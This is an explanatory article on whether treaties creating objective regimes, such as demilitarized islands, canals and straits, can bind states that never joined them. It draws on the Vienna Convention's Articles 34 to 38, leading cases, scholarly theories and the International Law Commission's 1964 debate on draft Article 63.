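# Objective regimes: treaties said to bind states that never joined them

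## What does treaty law say about states that stay outside a treaty?

In international law, an objective regime is a legal status, created by a treaty, that is said to hold for every state, including those that never joined the treaty. The usual candidates concern places, such as an island group without fortifications, a canal open to all ships, or a continent reserved for peaceful use. Lawyers disagree about whether any objective regime exists, because the ordinary rule of treaty law is that a treaty binds only the states that accept it.

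Suppose five states sign a treaty that declares a group of islands demilitarized, meaning that nobody may keep forces or fortifications there. Ten years later, a sixth state, which took no part in the talks and did not sign, wants to build a naval supply station on one of the islands. The five object, citing the treaty, and the sixth replies that the treaty binds only them.

Lawyers call the sixth state a third state, the term for any state that is not a party to the treaty in question, however many parties the treaty has. The definition comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for treaties.

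If the five states are right, the demilitarized status is valid erga omnes, Latin for "toward all". They could also make the narrower claim that the status is opposable to the sixth state. A rule or status is opposable to a state when others can rely on it in law against that state. If the sixth state had once promised the five in writing that it would leave the islands alone, the status would be opposable to it. The status would still not be valid erga omnes, because a seventh state that had promised nothing would not be bound by it.

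"Erga omnes" has another use, which causes confusion. The International Court of Justice uses "obligations erga omnes" to mean duties that each state owes to the international community as a whole, and its examples include the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. The German lawyer Theodor Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, points out that these examples are all rules of customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a general practice and accept it as legally required. Such rules bind all states whether or not a treaty repeats them, so they are not evidence that a treaty can bind states that never joined it.

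### Articles 34 to 38

The ordinary rule is usually called *pacta tertiis*, from the Roman maxim *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt* (agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties). The Vienna Convention has five articles on the subject. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who led the drafting for the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, told colleagues that the rule underlay the whole series, according to the UN record of the Commission's 891st meeting.

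Article 34 sets out the general rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. The next four articles cover how a third state consents, when the resulting obligations or rights can be revoked or changed, and how a rule in a treaty can bind a third state as customary law.

Under **Article 35**, a treaty provision creates an obligation for an outside state only if the parties intend it to and the outsider expressly accepts that obligation in writing. Silence is not enough, even after years of compliance. If the sixth state never accepted the obligation in writing, the five cannot rely on Article 35 against it.

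**Article 36** sets a lower standard for rights. The parties must intend to give the right to the outsider, to a group of states that includes it, or to all states. The outsider must assent, but the law presumes its assent until there is some sign to the contrary, unless the treaty provides otherwise. So if a treaty opens a canal to the ships of all nations, a state outside the treaty can send its ships through without accepting the right in writing. It must, however, comply with the treaty's conditions, such as tolls or inspection. Such conditions are the only way a treaty can burden an outsider that has put nothing in writing, and the burden lasts only as long as the outsider uses the right.

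Under Article 37, once an outsider has accepted a duty, the parties and the outsider must all consent before it can be revoked or changed, unless they had agreed otherwise. Rights are less secure, because the parties can withdraw a right unless it is established that they intended it to be irrevocable without the outsider's consent. Schweisfurth overstates this protection by describing Article 37 as though it protected rights and duties equally. An outsider that has built its trade around a right of passage therefore needs evidence of the parties' intentions, and its own reliance may not be enough.

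**Article 38** is a saving clause, under which nothing in the earlier articles prevents a treaty rule from binding a third state as customary international law, "recognized as such". There has been much argument over that last phrase.

None of the five articles mentions objective regimes, and lawyers still dispute what the omission means.

The Convention is itself a treaty, so its rule about outside states applies to it too. The United Nations lists 119 parties, well short of all the states in the world. Article 4 also limits the Convention to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them, and it first entered into force in January 1980. The classic treaties about islands, canals and Antarctica are older, so Articles 34 to 38 apply to them only so far as they match rules that exist independently of the Convention. That match is easy to show for the general rule, which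 an international court treated as beyond doubt decades earlier, but harder to show for the requirement that acceptance of a duty be in writing.

### A second agreement, or a direct gift?

Schweisfurth's account of how an outsider acquires a right or duty under a treaty best fits the pacta tertiis rule. The treaty contains an offer, and when the outsider accepts it, the offer and acceptance form a collateral agreement, which is separate from the treaty. The outsider does not become a party to the treaty and acquires no other rights or duties under it. An accession clause, by contrast, invites a state to join the treaty, and a state that accepts is no longer an outsider. On this view, Articles 35 and 36 apply Article 34 rather than make exceptions to it. Article 35 requires clear proof of consent, while Article 36 allows consent to be presumed.

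The collateral agreement theory works well for duties, since a written acceptance looks like one half of an agreement. It fits rights less well, because if the law presumes assent, a state can hold a right under a "collateral agreement" to which it has contributed nothing, perhaps without even knowing of the offer. This difficulty led to the rival view that states can confer a right on an outsider directly by treaty. The outsider may refuse the right, but it does not have to do anything for the right to exist.

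Both camps cite the same case, a customs dispute between France and Switzerland. After Napoleon's defeat the powers rearranged the borders around Geneva, and France agreed in 1815 to keep its customs line behind the Pays de Gex, a French district next to the city. Goods could pass between Geneva and its hinterland without French customs checks at the border. The Kingdom of Sardinia made a similar arrangement for part of Savoy in an 1816 treaty with Switzerland, and France inherited that obligation when it took over the territory. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles, to which Switzerland was not a party, declared these stipulations out of date and left France and Switzerland to settle the status of the free zones. France argued that the treaty had abolished the zones, or at least required their abolition.

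The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against France in *Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932), holding that the Versailles clause did not abolish the zones. Even if it had, the Court added, the clause could bind Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it. The judges determined that extent from a single document, a Swiss note of 5 May 1919, in which Switzerland accepted the clause but expressly refused to give up the zones. The pacta tertiis rule was therefore plainly in force fifty years before the Vienna Convention was. Although Switzerland had accepted the clause in writing, the judges did not say that acceptance had to be written.

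France also argued, as a fallback, that Switzerland had never held a legal right to the zones, only a favour from the powers, so ending them did not require its consent. The Court answered mainly that Switzerland had been a contracting party all along. It had signed the 1816 treaty with Sardinia. As for Gex, the powers had made a declaration to Switzerland in March 1815, the Swiss Diet had formally accepted it in May, and the zone formed part of the territorial settlement that followed. The Court found that this made the Gex zone contractual, and said it did not need to consider whether the zone was also a stipulation in favour of a third party.

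The Permanent Court considered the question anyway. It said that no one should lightly presume that states which include something favourable to an outsider in a treaty mean to give it "an actual right", but that nothing prevents sovereign states from doing so. In each case a court must find out whether the states meant to create such a right and whether the outsider "has accepted [it] as such". The Court applied this test to Gex and found that the powers had intended a right on which Switzerland could rely. It reasoned partly that the powers had asked Sardinia to concede a right in Savoy as the counterpart of the Gex arrangement, which would have made little sense if that arrangement were only a favour.

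This passage has had more influence than its place in the judgment warrants. It is an alternative argument, introduced with "were the matter also to be envisaged from this aspect", in a case the judges had already decided on the basis of agreement. It also leaves open whether a treaty confers a right on an outside state directly or through a collateral agreement with that state. The will of the treaty's makers creates the right, which supports direct conferral, but the outside state must have accepted it, which supports a collateral agreement. Article 36 is ambiguous in the same way, because the right "arises" from a provision of the treaty and the outside state "assents". The main difference between the theories concerns the period before the outside state has responded. If acceptance completes a bargain, the parties can presumably withdraw their offer during that period, but if the right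 exists from the start, it may already be too late to revoke it.

Neither theory helps the five states with the naval station, because both explain how an outsider gains a right. Defenders of direct conferral do not use this reasoning to claim that states can also impose a *duty* on an outsider.

### How a treaty rule becomes everyone's rule

Custom is the more promising basis for binding states outside a treaty, but the leading case shows how hard it is to establish. In 1958 a Geneva conference adopted a convention on the continental shelf, the seabed that extends from a coast. Under Article 6, neighbours that could not agree on a boundary had to use an equidistance line, whose every point is equally far from the two coasts, unless special circumstances justified another boundary. In the North Sea this method favoured Denmark and the Netherlands over West Germany, whose coast bends inward,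 so that equidistance lines drawn from either side close in on its share. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it. In 1966 Denmark and the Netherlands nonetheless drew a line between their own claims that presupposed the equidistance rule, and they maintained that the line was valid erga omnes (against all states), including West Germany.

The International Court of Justice rejected Denmark and the Netherlands' case in its *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment (1969), by 11 votes to 6 according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. The two states had argued first that West Germany had accepted the rule by its conduct. The judges held that a state that could have ratified at any time but did not should not lightly be taken to have bound itself some other way. West Germany would be bound only by estoppel, which required that it had clearly and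 consistently shown acceptance and that the other two had relied on this to their detriment. The judges saw no evidence whatever of that.

That left custom. A treaty may write down a customary rule that already exists, or fix in words one that is just emerging. It may also supply a new rule that later practice turns into custom, and for this last possibility the International Court set out what it would look for:

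- The provision must be of a "fundamentally norm-creating character", that is, fit to serve as a general rule of law.
- Participation in the treaty counts. If it is very widespread and representative, and includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects, it might be enough even without much passage of time.
- State practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, again including the specially affected states. A short period is no bar.
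- States must act as they do because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*.

Equidistance was weak on every point. Article 6 put agreement first and equidistance second, left "special circumstances" vague, and allowed states to opt out by reservation, which is odd for a supposed general rule. Ratifications were "respectable" but too few, and the convention had been in force for less than five years. Denmark and the Netherlands could point to some fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance, but more than half the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so their conduct showed only that they were applying a treaty. The judges found not "a shred of evidence" that the other states had felt legally compelled to use equidistance.

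The last two points make it harder to show that a treaty about a place has become custom. As more states join the treaty, fewer outsiders are left whose behaviour could prove a rule that exists apart from it. And when the rule is a prohibition, the evidence is that states have not done something. The Court adopted a passage from the older *Lotus* case (1927), under which abstention counts only if states were conscious of a duty to abstain. Most states have never built a naval station on the five states' islands, but most have never wanted to, so their abstention does not show that they felt bound.

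Even if the test is met, there is still the question of whether the outsider itself must have recognised the rule or whether recognition by states in general is enough. Schweisfurth takes the stricter view, that the outsider must have recognised it. He follows a study of the drafting by C. L. Rozakis, who thought that the words "recognized as such" in Article 38 could bear either reading but that the stricter one was truer to their history. The argument is about consent. If general recognition were enough, a group of states could write a rule, wait for it to become custom and then impose it on a state that had refused it from the beginning, evading Article 34 by calling the rule custom instead of treaty. The Soviet lawyer M. A. Korobova, whom Schweisfurth quotes with approval, said that the source of an unwanted rule makes no difference to the state in question.

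That is a real worry, but if every outsider had to recognise a customary rule individually, custom would add very little to Article 35 beyond removing the need for written acceptance. The International Court took the opposite position in 1969. It said that customary rules must by their nature have equal force for all members of the international community, and that no state can exclude itself from one at will. It also described treaty rules passing into custom and so binding countries that "have never, and do not, become parties". Most international lawyers agree with the Court but make an exception for a state that objects openly and persistently while the rule is still forming, so the sixth state would need to protest early.

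### Harm, interference, rights and duties

Much of the muddle about objective regimes comes from running together four different ways in which a treaty can affect an outsider.

A treaty most often affects an outside state by harming its interests. Schweisfurth gives the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1983. Article 45 required each member to limit its imports from non-member countries whenever export quotas were in effect. The stated aim was to stop non-members from increasing their exports at the members' expense. A coffee-growing country outside the agreement could lose a great deal of money, but it had no new legal duty. It could still grow as much coffee as it liked and sell it to anyone who would buy. The duty to restrict trade fell on the importing members, who had agreed to it. Military alliances work in the same way. In 1951 the Soviet Union tried to talk Turkey out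 of joining the North Atlantic Treaty. It was free to try, but it had no legal means of opposing a treaty that harmed its interests without infringing its rights.

A treaty can also change the facts to which an outsider's existing duties apply. Every state must respect the territorial authority of every other, so if one state cedes a province to another by treaty, outsiders must then respect the new owner's jurisdiction there. A peace treaty between two belligerents ends the duties that neutral states owed them during the war. Both treaties change outsiders' legal position without their consent, but as Schweisfurth explains, the duties themselves come from general international law, and the treaty only alters who benefits from them or whether they still apply. More broadly, outsiders have to respect other states' lawful treaties as a legal fact. They may campaign against such treaties, but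 they may not use illegal pressure to break them up.

Article 36 governs rights that a treaty offers to outside states. It can be hard to tell a right from a mere benefit. A state may benefit for decades from a neighbour's low tariffs or open port without having any legal claim to them, and the *Free Zones* test of "an actual right" is meant to distinguish the two. An outside state can always decline a right, so the treaty doesn't force anything on it.

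The last case is a new duty imposed on an outsider without its consent, and it is the only one that contradicts Article 34. Some treaties that seem to impose such duties do not. The 1961 drugs convention, for instance, has its supervisory board request estimates from governments outside the treaty, but the request does not oblige them to provide any. One suggested exception is Article 75 of the Vienna Convention itself, which deals with treaty obligations for an aggressor state. Schweisfurth reports the reply that the aggressor, by joining the United Nations, consented in advance to measures that conform to the UN Charter. He also rejects the argument of Soviet writers that the 1963 Test Ban Treaty and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty bound every state because world peace depended on them. In his view, a treaty's importance, or the fear that outsiders will wreck it, is a good reason to want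 universal membership but does not explain how a state that stays out comes to be bound.

The sixth state's naval station could fall under more than one of these headings, depending on who owns the islands. If they belong to one of the five, the sixth needs the owner's permission to build there because it must respect the owner's territory, with or without the demilitarization treaty. If the owner later invites the sixth state in, the owner breaks its promise to the other four, but the sixth breaks no obligation, because under Article 34 the treaty does not bind it. If the islands belong to the sixth state itself, the five have no case because, as Schweisfurth says, states cannot set up a legal regime for an area without the state that is sovereign there. If the islands belong to nobody, the sixth state needs no owner's permission, and the five would have to show that it had consented, that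 their rule had become custom, or that an exception to Article 34 applies.

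## How could a treaty bind states that never agreed to it?

For much of the early twentieth century, international lawyers thought that the pacta tertiis rule had an exception for treaties about places. Martín López (2010), in *Estudio sobre los regímenes objetivos en el derecho de los tratados*, says writers of that period were almost unanimous on this. They were less sure what the exception covered and usually gave a list, which included treaties on canals, rivers and international railways, treaties that neutralize a territory, boundary treaties, and sometimes peace settlements and the founding treaties of international organizations. In a 1973 Paris doctoral thesis on the subject, François Prévost found these treaties too varied for a general definition.

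Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer, led the treaty work of the International Law Commission (ILC) before Waldock. In his fifth report, the ILC's *Droit des traités* (1960), he complained that writers cited particular cases but made little effort to find the principle behind them. If treaties on international waterways really are an exception, some principle must make them one. Several lawyers have tried to propose one, and an invented case shows where their answers differ.

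### A strait and three outsiders

Suppose three states together own both shores of a strait and all the water in it. They sign a treaty with two parts. The first demilitarizes the strait by barring every state, party or not, from keeping a base, fort or anchored warship there. The second opens a channel that the three states have dredged and lit. Merchant ships of any nation may use it if they pay a fee and land no weapons.

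Three other states have navies in the region and know about the treaty from the start. Outsider A says nothing for twenty years. Outsider B protests within a month and repeats the protest whenever the subject comes up. Like A, Outsider C says nothing, but its merchant ships use the channel every week and pay the fee.

In the twenty-first year, one of the coastal states quarrels with the other two and invites A, B and C to open naval stations on its shore. As with the naval supply station, the host breaks its own promise, but because it has given permission, the outsiders do not violate its territory by coming. Only the treaty, or a rule that has developed from it, could prohibit them from opening the stations.

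### McNair's two kinds of treaty

Arnold McNair, a British judge at the International Court of Justice, had separate explanations for two kinds of treaty.

The first kind is the dispositive treaty, which transfers or fixes rights in territory. A state that owns territory can give away the territory or some of its rights there. Such a treaty works like the deed to a house, because once the transfer is complete, the new owner's title no longer depends on the deed. States outside the treaty then have to respect that title as they would any other. Malgosia Fitzmaurice, whom Martín López cites, adds that such rights survive after the treaty that created them ends. In a 1994 dispute between Libya and Chad, the International Court likewise held that a boundary can outlast the treaty that established it.

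Few lawyers would dispute this for boundaries and cessions. The reasoning is much weaker for the strait, because none of the coastal states gave up any of its shore. Each promised the other two to leave its own shore empty, and turning that promise into a right in the land requires a further argument.

McNair called treaties of the second kind "semi-legislative". The world has no legislature, but some matters need a general settlement, especially after a war. Sometimes a group of great powers, or a large number of states of all sizes, steps in to provide one. Other states get used to the arrangement, and McNair wrote in a 1950 opinion that it soon acquires a degree of acceptance and durability that reaches beyond the parties and gives it an objective existence. On this view, the treaty's makers act as a de facto government for the international community.

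Antonio de Luna, a Spanish member of the ILC, disliked this kind of reasoning because it would let the great powers decide what the general interest required. The victors of a war may write a wise settlement for everyone, but their strength does not give them a right to legislate. McNair's defenders can answer that his theory also requires other states to accept the arrangement, which takes time. On the day of signature, the treaty binds only the three coastal states.

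That answer makes the theory easier to defend but less distinctive, because if general acceptance turns the treaty into law, McNair has described something very close to custom. One difference may be that custom usually exempts a state that has persistently objected to a rule, while McNair's description includes no such exemption. Once every other state has accepted the demilitarized strait for twenty years, B seems to be bound despite its protests, much as a citizen is bound by a law she voted against.

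It is also doubtful whether this treaty qualifies. Three coastal states are not many, and they may not be great powers. The theory covers them only if being the states most concerned is enough.

### Servitudes

The servitude, a device from private law, seems to fit the case of the strait. It is a right over one piece of land for the benefit of another, such as a path across a neighbour's field or a ban on building in front of a neighbour's windows. The right attaches to the land, so someone who buys the field must leave the path open even though they never agreed to.

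If international law has the same device, each coastal state has not only made a promise to the others but also burdened its own shore for their benefit, and the burden stays with the shore. In private law, a landowner who may not build in front of the neighbour's windows cannot get round the ban by inviting a friend to build there. Similarly, the host cannot offer A, B or C a site for a naval station, because it no longer has an unburdened site to offer, and protest does not change this. Many writers who think that rights in territory are the common feature of objective regimes have this analogy in mind.

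J. L. Brierly, an Oxford professor and the ILC's first rapporteur on treaties, distrusted the analogy with servitudes. A true servitude must survive a change of owner, and Brierly thought that most so-called servitudes between states were ordinary treaty rights, enforceable only against the state that had granted them. In 1910, an arbitral tribunal had refused to treat United States fishing liberties off Newfoundland, held under an 1818 treaty with Britain, as a servitude. The United States had argued that they were one and that Britain therefore could not regulate the fishery alone. The tribunal traced the doctrine to the peculiar conditions of the Holy Roman Empire, where princes held territory under an emperor, and found it poorly suited to modern sovereign states.

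The servitude argument also risks being circular. A right in land is by definition enforceable against everyone, so anyone who calls the coastal states' arrangement a servitude has assumed what they needed to prove. Private law avoids this problem because a legislature or the courts have settled which promises can attach to land, and in many countries buyers can check for them in a public register. States have no settled list of promises that can attach to territory. They register treaties with the United Nations, which gives outsiders notice, but registration does not turn a promise into a right in territory.

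Defenders can reply that the list matters less than the owner's power. The three coastal states already have authority over the strait that every outsider must respect, and they are only dividing it among themselves. This is a fair point about the shore, but it fails for anything the coastal states did not already own. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court held that warships may make innocent passage through international straits in peacetime without asking the coastal state. If the three had closed the strait to all foreign warships, they would have been giving away a right of passage that belonged to B.

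### Fitzmaurice: respect without obligation

Gerald Fitzmaurice wanted to reach many of the same results without making any exception to pacta tertiis. In his ILC report he called the rule absolute and free of true exceptions. But he thought that stating the rule alone would give a very misleading picture of an outsider's position, because a state with no obligations *under* a treaty may still have some *in regard to* it.

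He traced the apparent exceptions to four principles:

- A state may actively consent, by a separate agreement or a binding declaration, to follow the treaty's rules without joining it.
- The law may presume consent, as when a treaty rule becomes a customary rule.
- Some consequences are automatic. A state that uses another's territory on terms laid down by treaty must keep to those terms, and a state that exercises a right must perform the duties attached to it.
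- States must respect the lawful international acts of others, including lawful treaties and the situations they create.

The third principle covers C's merchant ships. Like Article 36, it binds C to the channel's two conditions only while C uses the channel. If C would rather have a naval station than cheap passage, it can send its ships another way. If C's ships had kept to the natural waters of the strait, where general law already let them pass, their passage would not have implied that C accepted any new terms.

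Respect for lawful acts applies more widely. In an example close to the strait case, Fitzmaurice said that if a treaty demilitarizes a region, states outside the treaty should "in general" respect the situation. One of his draft articles would have required all states not to hinder the performance of lawful treaties between others, and another would have required them to recognize the situations such treaties create. By accepting the host's invitation, A, B and C would all be helping it to break a lawful treaty. B's early protest would not excuse B, because the duty does not depend on its consent.

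Outsiders who must respect the ban on bases seem no freer than if the ban bound them directly. Martín López reports that Fitzmaurice dismissed the idea of giving these treaties effect erga omnes as mysticism and esotericism. Yet under Fitzmaurice's draft, the burdens an outsider may have to bear include recognizing the "objective validity" of a status that applies erga omnes. Martín López therefore counts him, with some justification, as an implicit believer in objective regimes.

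Fitzmaurice left two differences between an outsider and a party. The outsider's duty is mostly passive, so the coastal states could not make B pay for the lights or help with inspections. The duty also covers only treaties that leave other states' rights intact, so on this reasoning B keeps its right of passage through the strait whatever the three states agree.

The dispute depends on what B loses when the treaty closes the shore to it. B may say that every sovereign state has a right to make agreements with a willing host. If so, the ban infringes that right and the duty of respect never arises. One could also say that B was merely free to ask for a site and the coastal states were free to refuse, so their joint refusal takes away nothing B was entitled to. The second description is more natural while the three states stay united, but the first becomes much stronger once one of them wants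 B to come.

Prévost thought the duty of respect was not a sufficient explanation, and the Vienna Convention does not contain it. Without that duty, the two coastal states that kept to the treaty still have a claim against the host for inviting B, but none against B for coming. Under Fitzmaurice's draft, an outsider's refusal to accept a burdensome provision does not by itself weaken the provision between the parties. If the treaty also required the parties to seek outsiders' compliance, each would owe the others a real effort to do so, as far as general law and its other treaties allowed.

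### Klein's status treaty

Eckart Klein's *Statusverträge im Völkerrecht* (1980) is a German study of treaties that give a territory a special regime. In Klein's view, the territory's status holds for states outside the treaty if the treaty settles that status in the general interest, its parties include the states with territorial competence (legal authority over the place), and the outside states do not protest.

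The conditions answer some of the problems with McNair's account. Great powers cannot dispose of another state's strait, because that state has to take part, and a private bargain between neighbours does not bind every state merely because it concerns land. According to Schweisfurth, Klein found that no such treaty has effect erga omnes by itself. The effect also depends on the outside states. A new customary status may form, or individual states may submit to the regime by recognizing it, by behaving as though they had joined, or by acquiescence, meaning silence that the law treats as consent because a protest would have been expected.

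State A is the standard case of acquiescence. It had a navy nearby and knew that the treaty claimed to cover every state, yet it did not protest for twenty years. If A had been a landlocked country on another continent, nobody would have expected a protest, and its silence would prove little. State C also stayed silent, and it took the treaty's benefits as well.

Martín López notes that the Vienna Convention requires written acceptance, and A has written nothing. Klein's side can reply that Article 35 governs duties that arise from a treaty provision, while acquiescence is a general doctrine about how states lose the right to object, which the Convention did not abolish. The coastal states would rely on A's conduct since the treaty, and use the treaty only to show what A had acquiesced in. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the written-acceptance rule much weaker than it looks, since states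 could avoid it for almost any long-lived treaty.

It does not account for B, which protested. Klein thought that custom and individual submission did not cover every case, so he favoured a further idea, *zuerkannte Kompetenz*, or attributed competence. On this view, other states attribute to the parties a power to settle the matter for everyone. They accept that the owners of a strait are the right ones to decide whether it has naval bases, rather than agreeing to the ban itself.

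Schweisfurth objected that an attribution of competence is easy to interpret as consent by the outsiders, even if one has to postulate that consent or treat it as given in blank. That interpretation is plausible for A, which might well have had some such general attitude, but strained for B. If B itself has to attribute the competence, its protest shows that it did not. If the community of states can attribute it on B's behalf, Klein's theory can bind a protesting state, but it no longer rests on B's consent in any ordinary sense.

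The condition about the general interest is also a problem. A quiet strait is good for everyone who trades through it, but the three may mainly have wanted to keep B's navy away. Waldock's draft article for the ILC also relied on the general interest, and De Luna's complaint applies here too, because somebody has to say what that interest is. Surya Subedi, writing in 1995, would relax the condition and let a regime serve the interest of a region or of only some states. This makes the strait treaty easier to classify as an objective regime, but makes it harder to explain why a state with the opposite interest should respect the treaty.

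### Cahier and Schweisfurth: no special category

Philippe Cahier concluded in his 1974 lectures at the Hague Academy of International Law that lawyers had been explaining something that hardly existed. He said the idea of treaties creating objective situations seemed to be mainly a creation of scholars.

Cahier argued that a special rule letting some treaties bind outsiders would have to be a customary rule, which requires supporting practice. He found the notion of an objective regime applied only twice, in disputes over the Åland Islands and Namibia, and two precedents are too few to establish a custom. He also thought both were weak, because the rules on state succession (the replacement of one state by another in responsibility for a territory) could explain the first, and the second did not need the notion at all. He concluded that the ordinary rules of treaty law apply, so a state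 outside a treaty is bound only if it consents.

Ronald Roxburgh had come to a similar view much earlier. In *International Conventions and Third States* (1917), he examined many of the supposed exceptions and found that custom could account for them. Fitzmaurice still regarded the book in 1960 as practically the only substantial monograph on the subject.

Schweisfurth combines the two lines of argument. He argues that every supposed objective regime rests on either the consent of the non-party states or custom, so Articles 35, 36 and 38 of the Convention already govern it. The Convention doesn't mention objective regimes, and he takes this to mean that the drafters rejected the category and left the treaties in it under the general rules. Shabtai Rosenne, an Israeli lawyer who wrote widely on treaty law, thought the omission left a gap that still needed filling.

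Schweisfurth's account is weak because it stretches "consent" too far. He praises the Convention for its rigid insistence on consent, but then accepts tacit accession, implicit recognition and acquiescence as grounds that fit within the Convention or general international law. He also accommodates Klein's consent in blank. A rule that requires written acceptance is different from one that silence can satisfy, and if a lawyer may postulate consent whenever a state outside the treaty seems to be bound, no case could count against the theory.

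His position is easier to defend if consent means, at a minimum, that the outsider had a way to refuse. A could have protested, and C could have protested or stayed out of the channel. On this reading, the theory implies that B is not bound. Custom does not bind B either. Schweisfurth's strict view of custom requires a state to have recognized the rule, which B never did, and on the more common view B counts as a persistent objector.

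State succession, which Cahier used for Åland, does not help the two loyal coastal states here, because it passes a burden to a state that takes over the territory, and none of the outsiders has taken over any part of the strait. On Cahier's approach, the two coastal states would have to prove consent or custom against each outsider separately.

### Later attempts

Writers since the 1990s have mostly tried to narrow the category or to find a firmer basis for it. One "cumulative" theory, built on the Antarctic Treaty, combines several of the grounds above. Subedi cautiously argued that the United Nations Security Council could impose a territorial or political settlement valid against all states if its resolutions had the elements of an objective regime.

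If the Council ordered every state to respect the demilitarized strait, B's protest would no longer matter. B is presumably a member of the United Nations, and members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. B would therefore be bound by the Charter, even though the order's terms came from the coastal states' treaty. Subedi's proposal may be the most practical one, but it does not show that a treaty can bind a state that never accepted it.

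Martín López defends objective regimes as a current part of international law. He first distinguishes terms that lawyers use interchangeably, namely objective treaties, objective law, objective situations and objective regimes. He treats treaties that establish objective regimes as a subcategory of a wider class. A treaty can be objective because it lays down general rules for everybody, though that claim conflicts with the requirement of consent. It can also be objective because it exists as a fact that outsiders have to take into account. He considers a treaty that founds an international organization the clearest example of this factual sense.

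The distinction applies to the strait. After twenty years, the empty shores, the lights and the steady traffic are facts, and B would be foolish to ignore them in its planning. But these facts do not by themselves oblige B to keep the shores empty.

Francesco Salerno wrote the chapter "Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes" in *The Law of Treaties Beyond the Vienna Convention* (2011). Its inclusion in a book with that title fits Rosenne's view that the Convention left something unfinished. Lawyers also still draw on private law. In *Der pacta-tertiis-Grundsatz im Völkerrecht*, Witte (2019) uses case studies and occasional private-law analogies to look for apparent and actual exceptions to the rule.

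Those who want an exception to the rule still bear the burden of proof. Waibel (2016), in *The Principle of Privity*, takes the classic statement of the rule from the Permanent Court's judgment in *Certain German Interests in Polish Upper Silesia* (1926). The Court added that, "in case of doubt", outsiders can derive no rights from a treaty. The presumption in Fitzmaurice's draft was broader and covered burdens as well as benefits. So if a tribunal is unsure whether the treaty binds B, B should win.

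### Who may accept the invitation?

The table shows whether the ban on naval stations applies to each outsider when the host invites it in.

| Theory | A: silent for 20 years | B: protested at once | C: used the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNair's semi-legislative treaty | Yes, if the treaty qualifies | Yes, once other states have generally accepted the regime | Yes, as for A |
| Servitude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
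| Fitzmaurice's duty of respect | Yes | Yes, unless the ban takes away a right B already had | Yes, and C must also meet the channel's conditions while using it |
| Klein's status treaty | Yes, by acquiescence | No, unless other states can give the parties competence on B's behalf | Yes, by acquiescence |
| Consent or custom only | Yes, if silence amounts to acquiescence; no if Article 35 is the only route | No | As for A; the channel's conditions apply only during use |
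| Security Council order | Yes, as a UN member | Yes, as a UN member | Yes, as a UN member |

Most of the theories reach different results only for B. Their reasons for holding A and C to the ban differ, but a lawyer advising either state would give much the same warning under nearly all of them. The main dissent is from those who read Article 35 strictly and reject acquiescence as another way to bind a state.

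This makes it hard to choose between the theories on historical evidence. If a canal or an island group kept its special status for a century and no outsider objected, McNair can attribute this to general acceptance, Klein to acquiescence, and Schweisfurth to consent. Telling the theories apart would need a case in which an outside state objected promptly, kept objecting, had no other legal duty to comply, and was still held to the treaty.

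There are decent arguments on both sides about how such a case *should* be decided. If one letter of protest is enough to escape, an objective regime binds every state except the ones most likely to break it, and the coastal states are no safer from B's navy. The opposing argument is that, if protest has no effect, three states can close a shore to B permanently without asking it, and B's only remedy is to persuade the states that shut it out. Defenders of consent can add that B's freedom would be limited anyway, because B still needs a host's invitation before it can build anything.

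Timing matters more for A. Suppose the invitation prompts A to protest for the first time in the twenty-first year. If A is bound by acquiescence, the protest comes too late, because the other states have relied on its silence for two decades. A state that became independent in the nineteenth year is in a better position. It had little time to object, and unless it has taken over part of the strait, nobody can fairly hold other states' earlier silence against it.

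## Why did the drafters of the Vienna Convention leave objective regimes out?

In 1964 Waldock proposed draft Article 63, under which an outsider that did not object to certain treaties within a fixed number of years would count as having accepted them. That time limit would have settled Outsider A's case. The ILC discussed the draft on 4 and 5 June 1964. Most members disliked it, and the Vienna Convention contains nothing like it. Lawyers who deny that objective regimes exist emphasize this history, so it matters exactly what the members rejected.

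Much of the debate over draft Article 63 was about whether it covered anything that draft Articles 62 and 64 did not. Draft Article 62 covered duties and rights that an outside state accepts, and draft Article 64 covered treaty rules that become custom.

### Waldock's draft

Under the first paragraph, a treaty qualified if its terms, and the circumstances in which states made it, showed that the parties intended to create general duties and rights in the general interest. Those duties and rights had to concern a particular territory, river or waterway, or a particular area of sea, seabed or airspace.

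Waldock meant the link to a place to keep the category small. He left out general law-making treaties, treaties that cede territory or fix boundaries, and treaties that found international organizations. Erik Castrén of Finland approved of these exclusions and also wanted to remove areas of sea and seabed, since Waldock's commentary showed he had only territorial waters in mind. Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga of Uruguay still thought a great many treaties could fit the definition, especially from an outsider's point of view. He had reason to worry, because the parties to almost any treaty about a place can say they acted in the general interest.

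The same paragraph required every state with territorial competence over the subject to be a party or to consent. This partly addressed an old grievance. The Soviet member, Grigory Tunkin, recalled that great powers had dominated when regimes were made for rivers such as the Danube and the Congo, sometimes without the participation of the states along the banks. A river treaty made that way would have failed Waldock's test. Castrén noticed that the commentary required the territorial state's *express* consent, while the article required only consent. Rosenne wanted to delete the consent option, so that the territorial state would have to be a party.

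Under the second paragraph, other states could accept the regime expressly or by implication. They would also count as having accepted it if they did not protest or otherwise show opposition within a set period. The period ran from the treaty's registration with the UN Secretary-General, and Waldock left the number of years blank.

Under the third paragraph, a state that had accepted the regime was bound by its general duties and could use its general rights on the treaty's terms. Under the fourth, unless the treaty said otherwise, the parties could amend or end the regime only with the agreement of accepting states with a substantial interest in how it worked. Castrén asked who would decide objectively whether a state had such an interest. Oddly, the fourth paragraph could also give a state that had merely kept quiet a veto over changes to other states' treaty.

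Suppose X is five and the demilitarized strait qualifies. A, which said nothing, is bound after five years, and its protest in the twenty-first year comes too late. If the coastal states want to lift the ban, they probably need A's agreement, since A has a navy in the region. C is in the same position. B protested within a month and is never bound. Waldock had therefore already given up the most controversial claim made for objective regimes, that they bind even a state that objects. He told his critics that there could be no question of imposing duties on states without their consent.

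### Too little or too much?

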